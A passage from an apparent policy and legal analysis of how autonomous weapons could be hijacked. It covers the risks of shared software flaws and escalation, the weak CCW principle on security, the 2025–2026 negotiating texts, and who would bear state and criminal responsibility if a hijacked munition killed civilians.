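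Now divide the fleet into four groups of 250, each with its own software and its own 1% chance of exploitation. If those chances are independent:

chance of losing all four groups = 0.01⁴ = 1 in 100 million

chance of losing at least one group = 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

| How the drones fail | Average loss | Chance of any loss | Chance of total loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independently, 1% each | 10 | Almost 100% | Effectively zero |
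| Through one shared flaw | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| Through separate flaws in four software variants | 10 | About 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |

Splitting 1,000 drones into four variants of 250, instead of using one design, makes it almost four times as likely that some will be hijacked, but the loss will usually be limited to one group. An army that could survive losing 250 drones but not 1,000 should prefer the variants. If 250 hijacked drones could do unacceptable damage to its own troops, it might prefer one well-protected design.

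The figure of 1 in 100 million depends heavily on the four variants being hacked independently of one another. If they share a component, and there is a 0.1% chance that an enemy exploits a flaw in it, the chance of total loss rises to about 1 in 1,000. Different weapons often share components. The Zaporizhzhia drones used a type of Nvidia computer that Ukraine's military intelligence also reported finding in a new Russian cruise missile, according to The Insider. Separate software would not protect weapons from a flaw in a shared chip, and an enemy who had hacked one variant would probably start looking for similar flaws in the others.

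Variants also have drawbacks. Engineers must maintain four programs, and if each gets less attention, the 1% chance may rise. At 2% each, the average loss doubles to 20. Vignard added that systems with different software may interact unexpectedly, and that testing whether they work together is expensive. Uniform weapons are easier to repair because one correction can fix them all, provided the owner finds the flaw before an attacker does.

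Weapons that people operate share flaws too, but their operators differ. Scharre argued that thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. His argument is persuasive for individual errors of judgement, but less so when every operator receives the same false map, because people with the same training and information may well make the same wrong decision.

An exploit can also spread beyond the government that developed it. Vignard recalled that in 2017 hackers leaked EternalBlue, an attack tool built by a government agency, and that others combined it with the WannaCry ransomware. If a state kept quiet about a flaw in a widely exported drone, knowledge of the flaw could leak in the same way, and armed groups might then exploit it.

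### Civilians, friendly forces and escalation

Scharre thought adversaries would have strong incentives to turn autonomous weapons against their owners. The Patriot shootings in Iraq were tragic but did not change the course of the war, whereas a large fleet of autonomous weapons that attacked its own side might. An adversary could also use the weapons to attack civilians, so that their owner appeared to have committed an atrocity.

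One visible hijacking might also take weapons that were not hijacked out of service. If the owner grounded the whole class, as Vignard expected, hijacking one drone in the fleet of 1,000 could ground the other 999. If the fleet used four software variants and investigators could quickly identify the one at fault, the owner might ground only 250.

*AI and Autonomy in War*, by the American defence research organisation CNA, is more sceptical about the danger from military AI. CNA found that common fears don't match the technology or ignore the larger process within which militaries use weapons. It judged the real risk of civilian casualties and attacks on friendly forces from these concerns to be low. Limits on where a weapon may go and how long it may operate could indeed contain a hijacking. But CNA was assessing common fears about AI, and a process that catches ordinary mistakes may work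 less well against an enemy who has studied it.

The largest possible harm is a war that neither government intended. Vignard warned that an intruder could deliberately provoke autonomous systems on opposing sides into a "flash conflict" before people had time to intervene. The comparison is with the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% in minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. American prosecutors later charged a London trader with market manipulation, though researchers dispute how much any one cause contributed. Regulators responded by introducing automatic trading halts. Scharre observed that no regulator can halt a war, so militaries would have to build in their own limits.

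SIPRI's later work suggests caution about this scenario. In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) accepted that failure or misuse of AI could escalate a crisis into nuclear conflict, but found it hard to imagine AI alone being the deciding trigger, since political tension, poor communication and unclear signals would matter at least as much. In SIPRI's announcement, Boulanin said that answers about how nuclear forces would adopt AI could "only be speculative", because the states concerned had not been open about it.

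A third party that hijacked one drone during a calm period would probably cause a diplomatic dispute and an investigation. During a crisis, the victim might have only minutes to decide who had ordered the attack. UNIDIR returned to AI's risks in a 2023 report, *AI and International Security*, because policy discussions still lacked a comprehensive analysis of how different kinds of risk are related. Hijacking illustrates how they are related, because whether a minor security flaw endangers peace depends on the weapon it affects and the political situation at the time.

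### Faster discovery of flaws

AI could speed up the search for flaws in civilian software. Vignard described automatic exploit generation, in which a program finds errors in software and writes working attacks that use them. If such tools doubled the number of known flaws and attackers kept exploiting the same share, the number of exploited flaws would also double.

Faster discovery of flaws in civilian software may carry over to weapons, but this is an inference, not an established finding. The best reason to expect it is that weapons contain civilian parts and open-source code, so a flaw found in an ordinary product may also exist in a missile. To find flaws in code that only a military uses, an attacker would first need a copy, which might come from a captured drone.

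Defenders can use the same tools, usually with better access to the code. In 2016 DARPA held a contest in which machines found and repaired flaws within seconds while looking for weaknesses in their opponents. According to Vignard, the Pentagon later hired the winning team to look for flaws in software the US military uses. If militaries fix what they find, faster discovery could make their weapons safer. Fixing flaws is harder than finding them, because a drone in storage or out of contact cannot receive an update, and publicly fixing a flaw in a civilian product may show an enemy what to look for in drones that still have it.

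## What states have agreed and who is responsible

In 2019 the parties to the CCW agreed on one sentence about hacking autonomous weapons, Guiding Principle (f). It says security "should be considered" when states develop or acquire such weapons, and it is not legally binding. The broader rules they had drafted by December 2025 address hacking only indirectly. If an intruder turned a weapon on civilians today, a court would have to rely mostly on older law.

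### From a question to a principle

The CCW's parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016. The last meeting recommended that a formal group study several topics, including the risks of cyber operations in relation to such weapons. The CCW's Review Conference, held about every five years, created that group, the GGE, in December 2016. According to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the conference also resolved to urge states to check whether any new weapon would break international law.

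In 2017 the GGE's first chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, asked whether autonomous weapons could be foolproof against hacking. By the end of 2018 the group had drafted ten "possible guiding principles", including one on security. In November 2019 the CCW's parties adopted eleven. The only addition was a paragraph on how people and machines interact, according to *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019) by Article 36, a British non-profit that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. The security principle kept its wording but moved from (e) to (f).

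### What the principle leaves open

Guiding Principle (f) lists four things to consider: the weapons' physical protection, non-physical safeguards "including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", the risk that terrorist groups acquire the weapons, and the risk that the weapons proliferate.

An official who reads about a security flaw, decides that the repair would cost too much and buys the drone anyway has still complied with the principle, because they considered the flaw. The principle sets no minimum standard of protection and does not require anyone to test the weapon against attackers or report a flaw. Principle (e), on legal reviews, has firmer wording, under which a determination "must be made".

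The principle applies when a state is developing or acquiring a weapon, so it does not cover most of the weapon's working life, such as when a military learns of a flaw five years after the purchase. It also does not specify who should do the considering. This is presumably the job of governments, but much of the code comes from civilian suppliers, who may not know of the CCW. The principle does not mention jamming or data poisoning, though the word "including" means it could still cover them.

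Article 36 objected that the same paragraph "could apply to any weapons system". In its view, states had restated a general duty to control access to their weapons and added some "high-tech" issues. It also thought the reference to terrorist groups set a bad precedent, because any party to a conflict can commit crimes of terror.

The objection is accurate, but a general duty can require different measures for different weapons. A locked armoury prevents most enemy misuse of a rifle, but it does much less to protect a munition whose satellite receiver, training data and suppliers are all open to attack. The Pentagon's testers also broke into weapons that nobody described as autonomous, so a principle limited to autonomous weapons would have excluded most of the weapons known to be vulnerable.

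Principle (g) goes further than (f). It asks states to assess and mitigate risks while they design, develop, test and deploy new technology in any weapon, whereas (f) asks them only to consider risks and does not extend to deployment. The group Article 36 noted that (g) also covers every weapon, yet thought it was perhaps the only principle that opened up some "productive space". So a bigger weakness in (f) than its generality is that each state decides for itself how much risk is acceptable and need not tell anyone what it decided.

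States could fill that gap themselves. The United Nations' *Chair’s summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) records discussion of applying the principles at national level, and several states later sent the group commentaries on how to do so. These commentaries are not binding either, but other governments can compare a state's conduct with them.

The United States already had a stricter rule. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires developers to minimise failures that could lead to unintended attacks or let unauthorised parties take control. Its definition of failure covers cyberattacks, jamming, spoofing and supply-chain infiltration. Testers must check that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts and takes realistic countermeasures. Uncrewed weapons that normally need an operator's approval must not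 start choosing their own targets when they lose contact, which rules out what Scharre called "fail-deadly" behaviour.

But the directive binds only the Pentagon, which can rewrite it, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive also sets no numerical standard for "minimise". It was in force for most of the period in which GAO found flaws in nearly every weapon tested. Those results show that weapons can fall well short of a department's security policies, but not that anyone broke the directive, because the weapons tested may not have been autonomous.

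### The rolling text of December 2025

After 2019 the GGE on LAWS moved from principles towards the "elements of an instrument", a phrase that leaves open whether the instrument would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who became chair in 2024, introduced the rolling text that year so that delegations could debate specific language instead of restating their positions. In the December 2025 version, the group recorded wording on which it had provisionally reached consensus, on the understanding that no part was final until the whole text was agreed.

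That version has no clause on hacking, spoofing or cybersecurity. Vignard observed in a 2017 paper for UNIDIR that diplomats discussed autonomous weapons and cyber operations in separate UN forums, with virtually no overlap between the experts who attended. That separation may be one reason for the omission.

The most important relevant clause prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. An army that knows an enemy can redirect its munitions cannot anticipate where they will strike. But no software is completely secure, so if a theoretical possibility of intrusion were enough to trigger the prohibition, it would cover every autonomous weapon. The clause makes sense only if it depends on how likely a compromise is in the circumstances, and the text sets no threshold for that likelihood.

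Another clause calls for states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. These limits would also restrict what an intruder could do with a hijacked weapon, unless the intruder could change them too. The text also says that the system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly "without human intervention". The drafters evidently had machine learning in mind, since they mention it. But an intruder who changes the parameters is a human intervening, so the clause, read literally, does not cover changes made by an intruder.

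The request for timely deactivation helps only if the owner notices the intrusion and the order gets through. The clause on testing calls for "realistic simulations" of use in operational environments. These ought to include jamming and spoofing, since the enemy will use both on any real battlefield, but a state could claim to have complied without including them. The clause on data has a similar gap because it concerns "unintended bias", and someone who poisons training data intends the bias.

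### The report of September 2026

The draft report that the chair circulated in July 2026 would have helped more. According to the ICRC, it required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and called for testing in realistic and variable environments. The ICRC urged states to keep these requirements, but the additions it proposed concerned attacks on people and on objects that are only temporarily military, not security against hackers.

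Most of the changes states then made weakened the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, along with references to design and development. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, shows that Armenia had wanted text on the transfer of these weapons and the risk of their reaching the wrong hands. The draft before delegates that day had no such text, although principle (f) mentions proliferation.

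In den Bosch presented the adopted report to the CCW's parties the following week. The transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, shows that he described "a broad range of risk mitigation measures" over a weapon's life. These could include security measures, but neither he nor Human Rights Watch mentioned hacking. Principle (f) therefore appears to remain the group's most specific statement on the subject.

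Losing traceability may matter most for hijacking. A traceable weapon leaves a record that investigators can use to reconstruct why it chose a target. Without that record, they will struggle to tell an intrusion from a malfunction. Removing design and development also leaves out the stage when engineers can build in security most cheaply.

Even the firmer sentences kept in the report may add little to states' existing duties. Shortly before the report was adopted, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the report created no new legal obligations. It understood "must" to refer only to duties that a state already had. Türkiye also said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, which an outside investigator of a suspected hijacking would want to see.

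### "Elaborate", not "negotiate"

By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter report sympathetic to a treaty, describes how the Review Conference of November 2026 ended.

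A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week, but by Thursday evening delegates had bracketed its key words as disputed. Early on Saturday 21 November they considered a much weaker version, to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m. the parties had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. The instrument's content and legal force are still undecided, and any party can block the result.

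Løvold thought that states serious about binding rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW. The prospects within the CCW may be slightly better for a rule on hacking alone, since Russia and the United States both accepted principle (f) and no government wants an enemy to control its weapons. A clause requiring states to protect their weapons might well pass. Governments would probably resist a requirement to disclose flaws, because a flaw in their own weapon may also exist in an enemy's, where they could exploit it.

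### When a hijacked weapon kills civilians

Suppose a state launches a loitering munition at tanks in a valley. An intruder exploits a flaw in its software, replaces the target list and sends it into a crowded market, where it kills 20 people. No court is known to have decided such a case, so general rules have to determine who is responsible.

The owner's duties begin before it fields the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges the treaty's parties to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers normally judge a weapon by its expected use, not by every possible misuse. A weapon used against a modern army should be expected to face jamming and spoofing, so a munition that regularly followed crude false signals onto the wrong target might fail the review, while one with a single obscure zero-day flaw would probably pass.

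The rolling text adds that states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies targets. This is sensible, but it could delay security fixes. A repair that protects a recognition model from adversarial examples may change how the model identifies targets, and troops would then have to wait for a legal review before installing it.

The protocol requires commanders to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians when they attack, including in their choice of weapon. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, but most states accept these duties as customary law, which binds everyone. What counts as feasible depends heavily on what the commander knew. If nobody knew of the flaw, the commander could hardly have guarded against it. If intelligence officers had warned that the enemy was hacking this model of munition, the commander should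 have used a different weapon, or at least limited the munition to a smaller search area and a shorter flight.

The case is harder if the procurement office knew of the flaw and never told the commander. This is plausible, given the slow repairs that GAO found. The commander may then be blameless, but the state could still be responsible for deploying a weapon it knew was unsafe, because the office and the commander both act for it. A criminal conviction is less likely, because war crimes generally require intent or recklessness, and an official who forgot to pass on a warning may have shown neither.

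The owner's responsibility for the deaths depends partly on the type of hijacking. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility. Under these articles, a state is responsible for conduct that breaches its obligations and that the law attributes to it. If an intruder seized the munition by replacing its target list, the intruder carried out the attack, and the owner would be responsible only for its own lapses. If the intruder instead diverted the munition with a false position signal, the owner's case would be weaker, because its own forces launched the attack and their weapon carried it out on bad information, much as artillery might fire on a false report from a scout. The owner would have to argue that the mistake was reasonable.

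The state that owns the weapon might also plead force majeure, meaning that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event made it impossible to comply. The Commission's articles rule out this defence for a state that contributed to the situation or accepted the risk of it. The plea would probably fail if the state knew about a flaw and left it unrepaired.

A soldier who hijacks a munition and deliberately steers it into a market commits a war crime, whoever owns the munition, and the soldier's state is responsible too. A defender who is only trying to save a headquarters has more latitude, but one who spoofs an incoming munition so that it lands on an apartment block instead of an empty field has chosen where it lands. A defender who merely jams the munition would be much harder to hold responsible for where it falls, because jamming doesn't direct it to a particular place.

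If the intruders are private hackers, a government is responsible for the strike only if they acted on its instructions or under its control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but held that it was not responsible for the rebels' violations because it had not had "effective control" of the operations. An international criminal tribunal later applied a looser test to organised armed groups, but the International Court of Justice kept its stricter test in 2007. A government that gave hackers an attack tool and let them choose the target might therefore escape responsibility for the strike, though it could have broken other rules by helping them.

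### Proving who did it

To hold a government responsible, investigators would have to show that someone compromised the munition, trace the intrusion to particular people, and connect those people to the government. The munition will have exploded, so much of the evidence will be in the control station's records, if the intruder left them intact. A spoofed navigation receiver may have logged only a plausible false route. Recordings from other receivers in the area might show roughly where the false signal came from, but they would not identify who ordered it.

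The parties also have reasons to mislead. An owner whose munition malfunctioned could blame a hacker, while a hijacker would call the strike a malfunction. An owner that was hacked might still keep its evidence secret, because publishing it would show other enemies the flaw. The rolling text calls for effective internal mechanisms to investigate possible violations, which leaves the first investigation to the state most likely to be harmed by the findings.

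An older case suggests that the victims' side would not always have to identify the intruder. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it ruled that Albania must have known about them and was responsible for failing to warn the ships. By analogy, a government acting for the people killed in the market could try to show that the owner knew of the flaw and launched the munition anyway, though the proof would probably be in the owner's classified files.
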